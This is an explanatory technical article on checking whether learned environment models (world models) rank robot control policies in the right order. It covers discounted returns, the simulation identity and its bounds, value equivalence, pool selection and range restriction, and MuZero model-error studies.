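# Testing whether a learned environment model ranks policies correctly

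## What the test compares

A learned environment model, which robotics papers call a world model, is a program that predicts how an environment will change after each action. Its developers train it on recordings of past behaviour. Engineers can use it to estimate how well control software will perform without running that software for real.

To check whether those estimates can be trusted, the test compares the model's predictions of how well several control programs will perform with their measured performance in reality. Whether the two rankings agree matters most, because engineers usually use the estimates to choose between programs.

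### Policies, returns and values

Suppose a laboratory has five versions, A to E, of the software that drives a robot arm, and the arm must close a drawer. Each version is a policy, a rule that chooses an action from what it has observed so far. Here the observations are camera images and the actions are motor commands. The arm, the drawer, the table and the lighting make up the environment. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts a trusted simulator as the environment if it serves as the ground truth.

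A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish. At each step the environment gives a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout. For the drawer, the reward can be 1 on the step when the drawer shuts and 0 on every other step, so the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Most real-robot work uses this scheme.

Other tasks pay out all the time. A walking robot may earn a little reward for every step at the right speed, and then it is usual to discount, which means giving later rewards less weight:

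G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls a value near 0 short-sighted and a value near 1 far-sighted. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. The effective horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 200 steps at γ = 0.995.

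Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has 37 percent of its full weight. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which presents a method for estimating policy values from recorded data, uses γ = 0.99 with rollouts of 768 steps on its main tasks, and the last of those steps weighs less than a two-thousandth of the first. A policy that goes wrong at step 700 therefore loses almost nothing. Discounting also gives faster policies higher values. If version A shuts the drawer at step 50 and version B at step 150, both succeed, but A earns 0.61 and B earns 0.22. Predictions and measurements have to use the same discount to be comparable.

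A single return says little, since the drawer starts in a slightly different position each time and the policy itself may act partly at random. What the laboratory wants to know is the expected return, the average over endlessly many rollouts. This is the policy's value:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) ]

Here π is the policy, H is the number of steps in a rollout, and E is the average over everything that varies from one rollout to the next. If the return is either success or failure and there is no discounting, the value is the probability of success.

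### Where the predicted value comes from

Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) describe the basic procedure in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. Each rollout begins at a state drawn from a set of recorded starting states. The policy picks an action, and the model draws a next state and a reward from the probabilities it has learned for that state and action. The policy then acts on the new state, and the process repeats until step H. The rollout's return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps taken by then. The predicted value is the average return over n rollouts. More rollouts reduce the random error in this average but not the error caused by inaccuracies in the model.

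After the starting state, the policy acts only on what the model generates, and the model continues from there. This is called a closed-loop rollout. In an open-loop check, the model predicts onwards from a stretch of real history. Yu and colleagues warn that many world models look strong open-loop but degrade sharply closed-loop, so good open-loop predictions are weak evidence that the predicted values are accurate.

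A robot world model generates observations as video frames. *PiL-World* (2026) describes the loop for vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The policy proposes a short chunk of actions, the model generates the frames that would follow, and those frames go back to the policy for its next chunk. In the data used in *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a complete episode chains about 20 to 30 such segments.

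Video does not include a reward, so a judge must decide whether, for example, the drawer ended up shut. Ma and colleagues use either human annotators or a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The predicted value is the share of generated rollouts judged successful, so a poor judge can make it wrong even when the video is right.

There is another way to get a predicted value, which is to stop the model early. Long rollouts give small errors time to build up. Some methods therefore run the model for only h steps and add a learned estimate of all the reward still to come. The estimate comes from a critic, a separate network that predicts the remaining return from a given state. For one rollout the sum is

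r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r̂_(h−1) + γ^h V̂(ŝ_h)

where the hats mark quantities that the model or the critic supplies, and ŝ_h is the state in which the shortened rollout ends. *Model-Based Value Estimation for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out this split under the name of model-based value expansion. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) puts a factor of (1−γ) in front of the same sum, which changes the scale of the values but not the order of the policies.

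Suppose a policy's value is estimated by adding a critic's estimate of later rewards to the rewards from a short model rollout. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step rollout and rewards that arrive evenly in a task without end, the model accounts for just under 10 percent of the total and the critic for the rest. Comparing such estimates with real returns therefore mostly tests the critic. Zhang and colleagues cut their rollouts at ten steps when they used the model to plan, that is, to pick the next action, but they used full-length rollouts to evaluate policies.

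A critic is also specific to one policy, because future return depends on which policy is acting. Evaluating fifty policies therefore requires fifty critics, but can be done with a single learned model. Zhang and colleagues consider this a major advantage of the model over methods that rely on a critic alone.

### Where the real value comes from

Nobody can observe an expected return directly, so the laboratory uses a Monte Carlo estimate, the average return over a finite number of real rollouts. In the conventional routine for robots, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoEval*, a person sets up the scene with some random variation in the starting position, runs the policy, marks success or failure, and resets the scene for the next trial. The fraction of successes estimates the probability of success.

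That estimate has its own error. If a policy's true success probability is p, the standard error of its success rate over N independent trials is √(p(1−p)/N). For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error over 20 trials is 11 percentage points. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports that real-robot evaluation still relies on fewer than 25 rollouts per condition, almost always without confidence intervals.

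*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the vision-language-action policy of the same name, gives a fuller comparison. On one type of robot, it reports results for four policies, each with 60 rollouts spread over 12 tasks, and gives every average success rate with its standard error. The error bars for OpenVLA and an older policy, RT-2-X, overlapped, and the table marks both as best. Results on a single task are weaker evidence because they come from fewer trials. Three of the policies picked up a Coke can in all five trials, and the fourth did so once.

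Simulators allow more runs of each policy. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to estimate its reference value.

### One point per policy

A scatter plot is a natural way to show both numbers for every policy, with one point per policy. Zhang and colleagues, for example, put the measured value on the horizontal axis and the predicted value on the vertical one. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The table below gives invented success rates for the five versions of the drawer software and the predictions of three imaginary models.

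| Version | Measured, 20 real trials | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Model 1 puts all five points on the diagonal. Model 2's predictions neither rise nor fall consistently with the measured values. Model 3's predictions tend to rise with the measured values, but the model ranks two pairs of versions in the wrong order (A above B, and C above D). Such a pair is called an inversion.

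The plot shows two properties. Calibration is how closely the predicted values match the real ones, which the plot shows as the points' distance from the diagonal. Ranking agreement is how closely the model's ordering of the policies matches their real ordering. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that halved every success rate in the table would be badly calibrated, with points well below the diagonal, but it would still put all five versions in the right order.

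Real data never look like the column for Model 1. With 20 trials per version, the measured rates differ from the true rates by around 10 percentage points, so even a perfect model's points would scatter around the line.

### Why anyone wants the test

Ma and colleagues describe evaluation as the primary bottleneck in developing robot policies, and cite OpenVLA's evaluation, which took 2,500 rollouts and 100 human hours. According to Zhou and colleagues, the comparison took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and people spent the hours resetting scenes, running the policies and recording the outcomes. That is roughly two and a half minutes of human time per rollout. The total leaves out the trials that the developers ran during development, which Zhou and colleagues say may have multiplied the effort several times over.

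Automation can reduce the human work in real trials. AutoEval, built by Zhou and colleagues, uses a learned policy to reset the scene and a learned classifier to recognise success, and it runs 500 episodes in 24 hours with about three calls for human help. The robot still has to make every movement, though, and at that rate 2,500 rollouts would occupy one station for five days. Conventional physics simulators don't need the robot, but someone has to build each scene, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate well.

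A learned model needs neither the robot nor a hand-built scene, and it can run many rollouts in parallel. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 generated segments, or about 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes at 20 to 30 segments each. Three annotators still scored each rollout. An accurate automatic judge would remove most of that work.

The obvious use is screening. Suppose the laboratory has fifty versions of its software instead of five. These are its candidate pool, the set of policies from which it will choose one. Fifty real trials of each would take 2,500 rollouts, as many as OpenVLA's whole comparison. If a model can rank the fifty tolerably well, the laboratory can try just the top five on the robot, which takes 250 rollouts. If the model can't, the laboratory may discard its best version without ever running it on the robot. Testing the model also takes real trials, because some policies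 have to be run both in the model and on the robot. The model saves trials afterwards, on policies that nobody has yet tried.

A reliable ranking from a model would also be useful outside robotics. Fu and colleagues point to healthcare and recommender systems, where trying out a new policy on real people can be costly or dangerous. In those settings, the ranking would help avoid expense and harm as well as save staff time.

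### Origins

The test predates the current robot world models and comes from offline policy selection, the problem of picking the best of several policies from logged data alone. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies per task and plotted the estimated value of each against its actual value over 100 episodes. Their estimates came from critics, not from an environment model, and they worked only in simulation because it was hard to measure the actual values of so many policies on physical robots. A year later Fu and colleagues published their benchmark, which had 10 to 96 policies per task and included learned environment models among the methods compared. Robotics researchers made much the same plot using hand-built simulators. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation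 Policies in Simulation*, imitated two common robot setups and compared simulated with real success over some 1,500 episodes. They wanted a simulator just realistic enough that a policy which did better in it would also do better on the robot, not an exact replica of the real scene.

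## Which model errors change the ranking of policies

Every learned model makes errors, but many of them don't change the ranking of policies. Which errors matter depends on what the laboratory wants from the model.

### What the model is for

If the laboratory with the drawer uses its model to estimate how often one version of its policy succeeds, perhaps because a customer requires a 90 percent success rate, the predicted rate itself has to be accurate. If it uses the model to pick the best of five finished versions, it needs only the right order. If it lets an optimiser search for a new version inside the model, the model has to be right about policies that do not exist yet.

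According to Yu and colleagues, developers who claim that a model can evaluate policies should show closed-loop rollouts of fixed policies and compare the resulting values or ranking with real ones. Developers who claim that it can improve policies should show a real improvement under a fixed budget, along with tests for model exploitation. Ranking fixed policies well is weaker evidence that a model can improve policies, because an optimiser can push a policy into situations that none of the tested policies reached.

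Among roughly forty papers whose models could plausibly be used to make decisions, Yu and colleagues found only about a dozen that measured ranking agreement for fixed policies. The papers more often reported how accurately the model predicted recorded images, or the final success rate of a trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers declare a "decision contract" in advance, which names the tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions, the rollout length and the intended use.

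High-quality video is weak evidence that a model ranks policies correctly. *WorldArena* (2026) scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality and also tested them as sources of training data, policy evaluators and planners. Models with high visual quality did not necessarily perform well in those roles.

### Accurate prediction and good control

Developers usually train a model to predict the next state or frame, but Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that lower prediction error often does not lead to better decisions. They named this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the likelihood (the probability the model assigned to recorded next states) with the reward a planner earned by using it. Likelihood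 and reward tended to rise together when likelihood was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states.

They then adjusted only the last layer of one cart model, about 1 percent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly.

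The same thing happens in recent models without any sabotage. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, gave extra training to a model that predicts a compressed representation of the next image, and used it to plan how to push a block. The first pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32 percent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. Four more passes cut the error by another 11 percent, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from these five passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

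That figure calls for caution because, as Cheung and He note, a single one of their evaluations cannot resolve differences below about 4 to 7 percentage points, and the correlation becomes −0.88 if the starting model is included. Their experiment suggests that prediction error distinguishes a mediocre model from a decent one but is uninformative beyond that point. The length of the task may also matter. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses three checkpoints of a navigation model, which is a very small sample. One-step accuracy ranked them correctly for nearby goals, but the least accurate checkpoint was the best at reaching distant goals.

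All these experiments concern planning, where the model helps choose the actions, rather than the ranking of finished policies, but the likely cause applies to both. Training penalises every prediction error according to its size, but an error changes a policy's estimated value only if it affects reward in situations the policy reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the images badly but still gives every policy its correct value. The paper also describes the opposite case, a model that is 99 percent accurate on average but fails on the one transition that matters.

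### From one-step errors to a value error

The link between prediction errors and values can be made exact. Take one policy, and let a be the action it chooses in state s. (If the policy acts at random, every line below also averages over its actions.) Write v(s) for the policy's real value from s onwards, and v̂(s) for the value from s onwards according to the model. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which splits a value into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows:

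v(s) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

v̂(s) = r̂(s, a) + γ Ê[v̂(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the real next states, and Ê averages over the ones the model generates. Now subtract the second line from the first, and both add and subtract γE[v̂(s′)], which is the model's valuation of the real next states. The terms regroup into

v(s) − v̂(s) = b(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) − v̂(s′)]

where

b(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) + γ (E[v̂(s′)] − Ê[v̂(s′)])

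The one-step error b is the error in the reward plus the error in the next state. The next-state error counts only to the extent that it changes the value of v̂, the model's own value function.

The last term of the regrouped equation is the same value error one step later, so the equation applies to it again, and again after that. Repeating the substitution gives

v(s₀) − v̂(s₀) = E[ b(s₀, a₀) + γ b(s₁, a₁) + γ² b(s₂, a₂) + … ]

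where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy visits in reality. The weights add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the sum equals 1/(1−γ) times a weighted average of b. Averaging over starting states as well gives the simulation identity:

V(π) − V̂(π) = 1/(1−γ) × (average of b over the steps that π really takes)

Ariq and Ahmad (2026) state it in this form in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. It is exact as long as the state contains everything the next step depends on and the model uses the same states and starting conditions as the real environment. For fixed-length rollouts without discounting, the same derivation gives a plain sum of the one-step errors.

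Suppose the drawer robot has to grip the handle once per rollout. The grip holds 80 percent of the time in reality but 70 percent of the time in the model. The model gives a 0.9 chance of success once the handle is held and no chance after a missed grip. The one-step error at the grip is (0.8 − 0.7) × 0.9 = 0.09, so if the model is right about everything else, its predicted success rate is 9 percentage points too low. If the model also gets the colour of the table wrong in every frame, that error does not change the predicted success rate as long as the colour affects neither the policy's actions nor the judge.

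Because b contains v̂, two models that make the same one-step errors from real images can have different values of b. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) describes a simple shooting game whose targets have moving bullseyes. The models in the example take only the current image as input, so they can't predict which way a bullseye will move next. The model with the lowest possible one-step error generates a slightly wrong image, then a worse one from that, and within a few steps its targets dissolve. Another model makes the same errors from real images but recovers from them afterwards, and only this one is useful for planning. The first model's v̂ is far too low for its own slightly wrong images, which makes its b much larger.

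### The worst case

The identity requires the average of b, which nobody knows in advance. The older simulation lemma replaces it with a worst-case limit. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

|v(s) − v̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward in any state. ε_T is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, and half of it is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. The transition term contains the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can spoil all the reward that comes after it.

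The square makes the bound very loose for long tasks. Suppose the rewards are right and the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at every step. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the bound is 99, which excludes almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that the classical argument counts some of the probability more than once, as though a rollout that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. Their corrected bound in the second case is about 50, and it cannot be lowered because they construct an example that reaches it. In that example, a policy really receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of entering a state with no reward and no exit, which halves its value.

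*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version that is closer to how developers train models. It replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error on the training data, and adds a term for how much the policy's behaviour differs from that of the policy that collected the data. If the two policies behave very differently, the guarantee is weak even when the model fits the training data well.

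Each of these bounds applies to a single policy. To guarantee a ranking with them, the laboratory would have to assume that the model overrates one policy and underrates the other, each by the full bound. With bounds of 50 on a scale of 100, no predicted lead would be large enough. That assumption is far too pessimistic if the model makes similar errors about both policies.

### Only the difference between errors matters

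Ariq and Ahmad therefore write down the simulation identity for two policies, π and μ, and subtract one from the other:

[V(π) − V(μ)] − [V̂(π) − V̂(μ)] = 1/(1−γ) × (average of b_π over π's steps − average of b_μ over μ's steps)

The left side is the error in the predicted gap between the policies. Anything common to both averages cancels on the right.

Let e(π) be the value error V(π) − V̂(π), which is positive when the model underrates the policy. If π is better than μ by g, the model inverts their ranking exactly when e(π) − e(μ) is greater than g.

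The table shows invented success rates for five newer versions of the drawer software. This time the second column gives the true values, not estimates from a few trials.

| Version | Real value | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| G | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| I | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Model 4's estimates are 20 points too low for every version, so it ranks them all correctly. Model 5's estimates are never off by more than 3 points and are exactly right for three versions, but they are 3 points too high for F and 3 points too low for G. G is really 4 points better than F, and these errors shift the gap by 6 points, so Model 5 ranks F above G. Model 5 is far better calibrated by any measure, but a laboratory choosing between F and G would do better with Model 4.

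A model can rank policies correctly even if its errors differ from policy to policy. For example, a model that halves every success rate keeps the order, because its errors for any two policies differ by only half the real gap between their success rates.

The errors do have to be similar across the whole candidate pool. Suppose the laboratory adds an old hand-written controller with a real success rate of 0.55, and Model 4 predicts that rate correctly. Model 4 then ranks the controller above F, G and H, which all have higher real success rates, so the accurate prediction produces three inversions.

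*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) uses a similar construction to show that ranking policies from recorded data alone is not always easier than estimating their values. The proof works by repeatedly comparing the policy of interest with an alternative, and adjusting the alternative after each comparison until its value is close to the unknown one. A method that always picked the better policy could therefore also estimate values, so in the worst case it needs as much data. Whether cancelling errors make ranking easier depends on the particular model and pool of policies, so a laboratory cannot assume that they will.

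### Shared errors and different behaviour

Errors in real models are neither identical nor unrelated, so it helps to separate the part that two policies share. Ariq and Ahmad do this with a reference function c, which assigns a shared error to each combination of state and action. For any choice of c, the error in the predicted gap is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of

- the average of |b_π − c| over π's steps, plus the average of |b_μ − c| over μ's steps
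- the absolute difference between the average of c over π's steps and its average over μ's steps

The first line is policy-specific error, the error left after removing the shared pattern. The second comes from differences in behaviour. Even if the model's error in any given situation is the same for both policies, one may encounter that situation more often. If version J shuts the drawer with a fast shove and the others push slowly, a model that predicts fast contact poorly will give a wrong estimate for J alone.

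Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values can reach 100. Suppose also that the model underrates each step by 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the state and action, and that each policy's errors stay within 0.001 of this shared pattern. Both predicted values are then roughly 8 to 10 points too low. If the policies overlap in 90 percent of their steps, weighted by the discount, the policy-specific part of the bound is (0.001 + 0.001)/0.01 = 0.2. The behavioural part is at most the range of the shared error times the fraction of steps that differ, divided by 1−γ, which is 0.02 × 0.1/0.01 = 0.2. A policy that the model puts more than 0.4 points ahead is therefore really better. Adding two separate bounds would require a lead of about 20.

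If the shared error is the same at every step and all rollouts have the same length, the behavioural part is zero, because the average of a constant does not depend on which states the policies visit. If rollouts instead stop as soon as the drawer shuts, a model that underrates every step by the same amount lowers the scores of slow policies more than those of fast ones.

The bound also limits regret when the laboratory chooses the policy that the model ranks first. The regret is then at most the bound for the pair consisting of that policy and the truly best one. Errors on other pairs do not affect this limit.

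Real trials are still necessary because the one-step error b contains the real transition probabilities, so nobody can calculate the bound from the model alone. The bound can, however, help predict which rankings should be reliable. Ariq and Ahmad expected policies to be easiest to rank correctly when they were checkpoints of one training run, which tend to behave alike, and harder when they came from different training algorithms. But in their experiment with 45 policies per task, this held on only one of two tasks.

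*Wrong Together* (2026) measured how much error is shared among simulators that predict how people in different countries answer questions. All the simulators had 58 percent of the error variance in common. Of that common part, 65 percent was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The rest, 21 percent of the total error variance, did not cancel, and comparing the simulators with each other could not reveal it because they all made the same mistake. These percentages may not carry over to robots, but a laboratory that finds that its learned models agree still cannot rule out a shared error that affects its comparisons.

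A model can also learn the differences between outcomes directly. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, start simulated rollouts from the same state with the same random disturbances, vary only the first action, and train a network on how the outcomes differ. The training data therefore exclude anything that happens regardless of the action. In early experiments, this method ranked actions better than models trained to predict complete futures. Comparing whole policies is harder because their rollouts can differ in every action, not just the first, and reach very different states.

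### Value equivalence

The identity implies that a model can be wrong about a great deal and still give the right values. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls a model value equivalent to the environment, for a stated set of policies and functions, if every Bellman update using those policies and functions gives the same result in both. Each function assigns a number to every state. A Bellman update replaces each state's number with the policy's expected next reward plus the discounted average of the function over the next states.

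When the set of policies and functions is small, many different models qualify, and a developer can choose the one that is easiest to learn. Each policy or function added to the set can rule some of them out. If the set includes all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) dropped the arbitrary functions and required only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value from every state. Even when the set contains every possible policy, many imperfect models can meet this requirement, because they can be wrong about features that affect no policy's value, such as the background of an image. Any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment.

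A model can rank a fixed pool of policies correctly without being value equivalent. Model 4 in the table is not value equivalent for any of the five versions, but it still orders them all correctly. However, getting the best achievable value right is not enough. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between slot machines. A model that has the correct payout for the best machine meets that requirement even if its figures for all the others are arbitrary, and those figures can put a bad machine above a good one.

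Value equivalence has also influenced how developers train models. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, argue that a model of limited size should not use its capacity on details like the clouds in a car's video feed, and they study training losses that penalise errors in value instead. They prove that one such loss, from the planning program MuZero, is biased in how it learns values when the environment is partly random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, extend the criticism to the wider family of these losses, which as normally used do not always recover the correct model and values. A model trained for accurate values therefore still needs its values checked.

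The check holds only for the policies it covers. Grimm and colleagues show that if the set of policies leaves out the only optimal one, a model can value all the others correctly, undervalue the missing one, and so lead to a worse choice. They also construct a model that gives the correct value to every policy that always takes the same action in a given state, but the wrong value to some policies that choose at random. A small change in how a policy runs can therefore take it outside the set. If the laboratory compares its drawer policies with their random variation switched off, and later runs them on the robot with it switched on, it is running different policies from the ones it compared.

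## Choosing policies and collecting returns

A test's result depends heavily on which policies it includes, and also on how the rollouts are run and how many real trials each policy gets.

### Which policies to test

The test policies should resemble the ones the model will later rank. If the drawer laboratory will use its model to pick the best checkpoint of a training run, the test should include checkpoints, some of them late ones that differ little from each other. Comparing training methods requires test policies from several methods, because the model may predict one method's typical movements well and another's badly, and a pool from a single training run can't reveal that.

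In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) describe a way to rank policies using real trials, in which a learned model's predictions can help decide how to allocate those trials. For two of their tasks, they deliberately varied the policies by training some only on successful demonstrations, giving others little data or demonstrations that included failures, and adding two general-purpose policies. The correlation between the world model's scores and the real ones was 0.89 for folding a towel but only 0.18 for putting a carrot in a bowl. (The correlation, written r, is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they show no such tendency.) A varied pool of policies therefore does not guarantee a high correlation.

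Very small pools of policies give erratic results. Badithela and colleagues also compared simulated and real success for groups of three policies, and the six correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.997. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct, compared with one in 120 for five policies.

### How widely the policies should differ in quality

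Suppose the real success rates in a pool of policies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the model's predictions equal the real rates plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Real differences then account for 400/(400 + 94) = 81 percent of the variance in the predictions. The correlation between predicted and real rates is the square root of that share, 0.90.

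Now keep only policies of similar quality, so that the real rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, 0.3 times the original. The model is the same and its errors are as large as before, but real differences now account for only 36/(36 + 94) = 28 percent of the variance. The correlation falls to 0.53. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the general formula is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

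where u is the new spread of real values divided by the old one. The formula assumes that predictions follow real values along a straight line, that the errors are equally large for good and bad policies, and that the smaller pool was selected by real value alone.

Both correlations are correct for their own pools. But developers usually discard weak versions early, so the policies left for the final choice tend to have similar real values. A correlation of 0.90 from a pool full of half-trained checkpoints is weak evidence of how well the model would choose between those remaining policies. A report of the test should give the spread of the real values next to the correlation.

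A single weak policy can produce a high correlation between predicted and real scores even when the model ranks the other policies poorly. Badithela and colleagues used seven policies from RoboArena, a benchmark whose participants run general-purpose policies on real robots in many different scenes. One policy, PG-Bin, had an average progress score of 0.05 out of 1, and the other six scored between 0.35 and 0.46. The world model Ctrl-World evaluated all seven in 40 scenes. Its scores correlated highly with the real ones when PG-Bin was included, but the correlation was 0.05 among the other six.

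Removing PG-Bin cuts the standard deviation of the real scores from 14 points to less than 4. The world model's scores separated PG-Bin, a very poor policy, from the six reasonable ones, but were almost no help in ranking those six. Ranking them is hard even with real trials. A separate set of 20 real trials per policy didn't rank the six well, and three of them remained statistically indistinguishable after all the available real evaluations, more than 5,000 across the seven policies.

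A few weak policies are still worth including, because a model that can't rank obvious failures below better policies isn't much use for screening. The laboratory should calculate the agreement both with and without them.

### Keeping tasks apart

Pooling several tasks in one calculation can also produce a high correlation, because some tasks are harder than others. For example, stacking bowls is easier than threading a ring onto a peg. A model that predicts higher success at stacking bowls for every policy can get a high pooled correlation even if it cannot rank the policies on either task.

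For example, *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for training robots partly from videos of people, on four tasks, using a simulator reconstructed from real scenes. Simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.89 across the combinations of method and task. In simulation, the four methods averaged 65 percent success on placing a mug and 56 percent on stacking, but only 13 percent on each of the other two tasks. Differences between tasks account for about 73 percent of the variance in the simulated success rates.

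A simulator that got each task's average right but shuffled the methods at random within every task would still have an expected pooled correlation of about 0.73, if the real rates vary in the same proportions. The reported 0.89 is higher, which suggests some agreement within tasks as well, but the pooled figure doesn't measure how much. The comparison also differs from a test of fixed policies, because Xiao and colleagues trained one policy for the simulator and another for the robot in each combination.

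The remedy is to measure agreement within each task and then average the results. Pooling results across tasks makes sense only if the decision involves several tasks, such as choosing which jobs to give a robot.

### Policies unlike the training data

A model is usually most accurate for the policies that produced its training data. The most detailed study of this concerns MuZero, a DeepMind program published in 2020 that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero is now dated, but the study's design is still a good template.

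MuZero's model encodes the current state in compressed form, steps this code forward one action at a time, and predicts rewards, values and likely actions. It is trained for value equivalence, not to predict the next image. Before each move, a tree search tries out sequences of actions in the model, and a separate output, the policy prior, guides which actions it tries. The search produces the behaviour policy, which is used to play the game and collect the model's training data.

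In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The agents for each game differed only in their random seeds, and each was saved at several stages of training. The researchers measured the model's error by comparing the discounted reward that a sequence of actions earned in the real game with the reward the model predicted for the same actions. Because the policies chose their actions from real states, this comparison leaves out the errors that arise in a closed-loop test, when a policy reacts to a state the model got wrong.

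The errors for the agent's own behaviour policy were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

The researchers then measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games. In all three games and at every stage of training they examined, the error was larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose.

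In the experiment closest to a ranking test, He and colleagues used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Models were most accurate for the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, and they suggest that five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ visibly.

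The doctoral thesis *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (He, 2025) repeated this experiment with a horizon of 50 steps. In Cart Pole, where the maximum return over that horizon is 50 points, the earliest model's average error was 6.4 points for its own policy and 22.7 for the final one. The final model's average error was 3.8 points for its own policy and 3.7 for the earliest. The problem in Cart Pole therefore arose mainly when early models evaluated later policies. This matters to a laboratory that tests a model on today's policies and then uses it on next year's. Breakout again fitted the pattern less well, since the final model's error was smaller for the earliest policy (2.1) than for its own (2.8).

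None of these experiments measured ranking. The earliest Cart Pole model had almost the same average error for each of the last three policies, between 21.6 and 22.7 points. If those errors all had the same sign and similar sizes, they would largely cancel when the three policies are compared. The published averages don't include the sign, so they don't show whether the errors would cancel.

He et al. also found that planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout when they switched off the policy prior, which left the search free to try any action. In Cart Pole, they showed that the prior kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller.

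They warned that their conclusions might not apply to models trained with other losses. The bias that Voelcker and colleagues analysed in MuZero's loss probably doesn't explain the errors, because these games were deterministic. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025) tested two additions to the loss, with a limit of about 100,000 game steps. Keeping the predicted codes close to the codes of the real next images raised average scores in Pong and Breakout but lowered them in Ms. Pac-Man. Making the model reconstruct the images didn't help in any of the three games. Popovici had only five to ten runs per setting and measured game scores, not value predictions, so it is unclear whether either addition helps a model evaluate unfamiliar policies.

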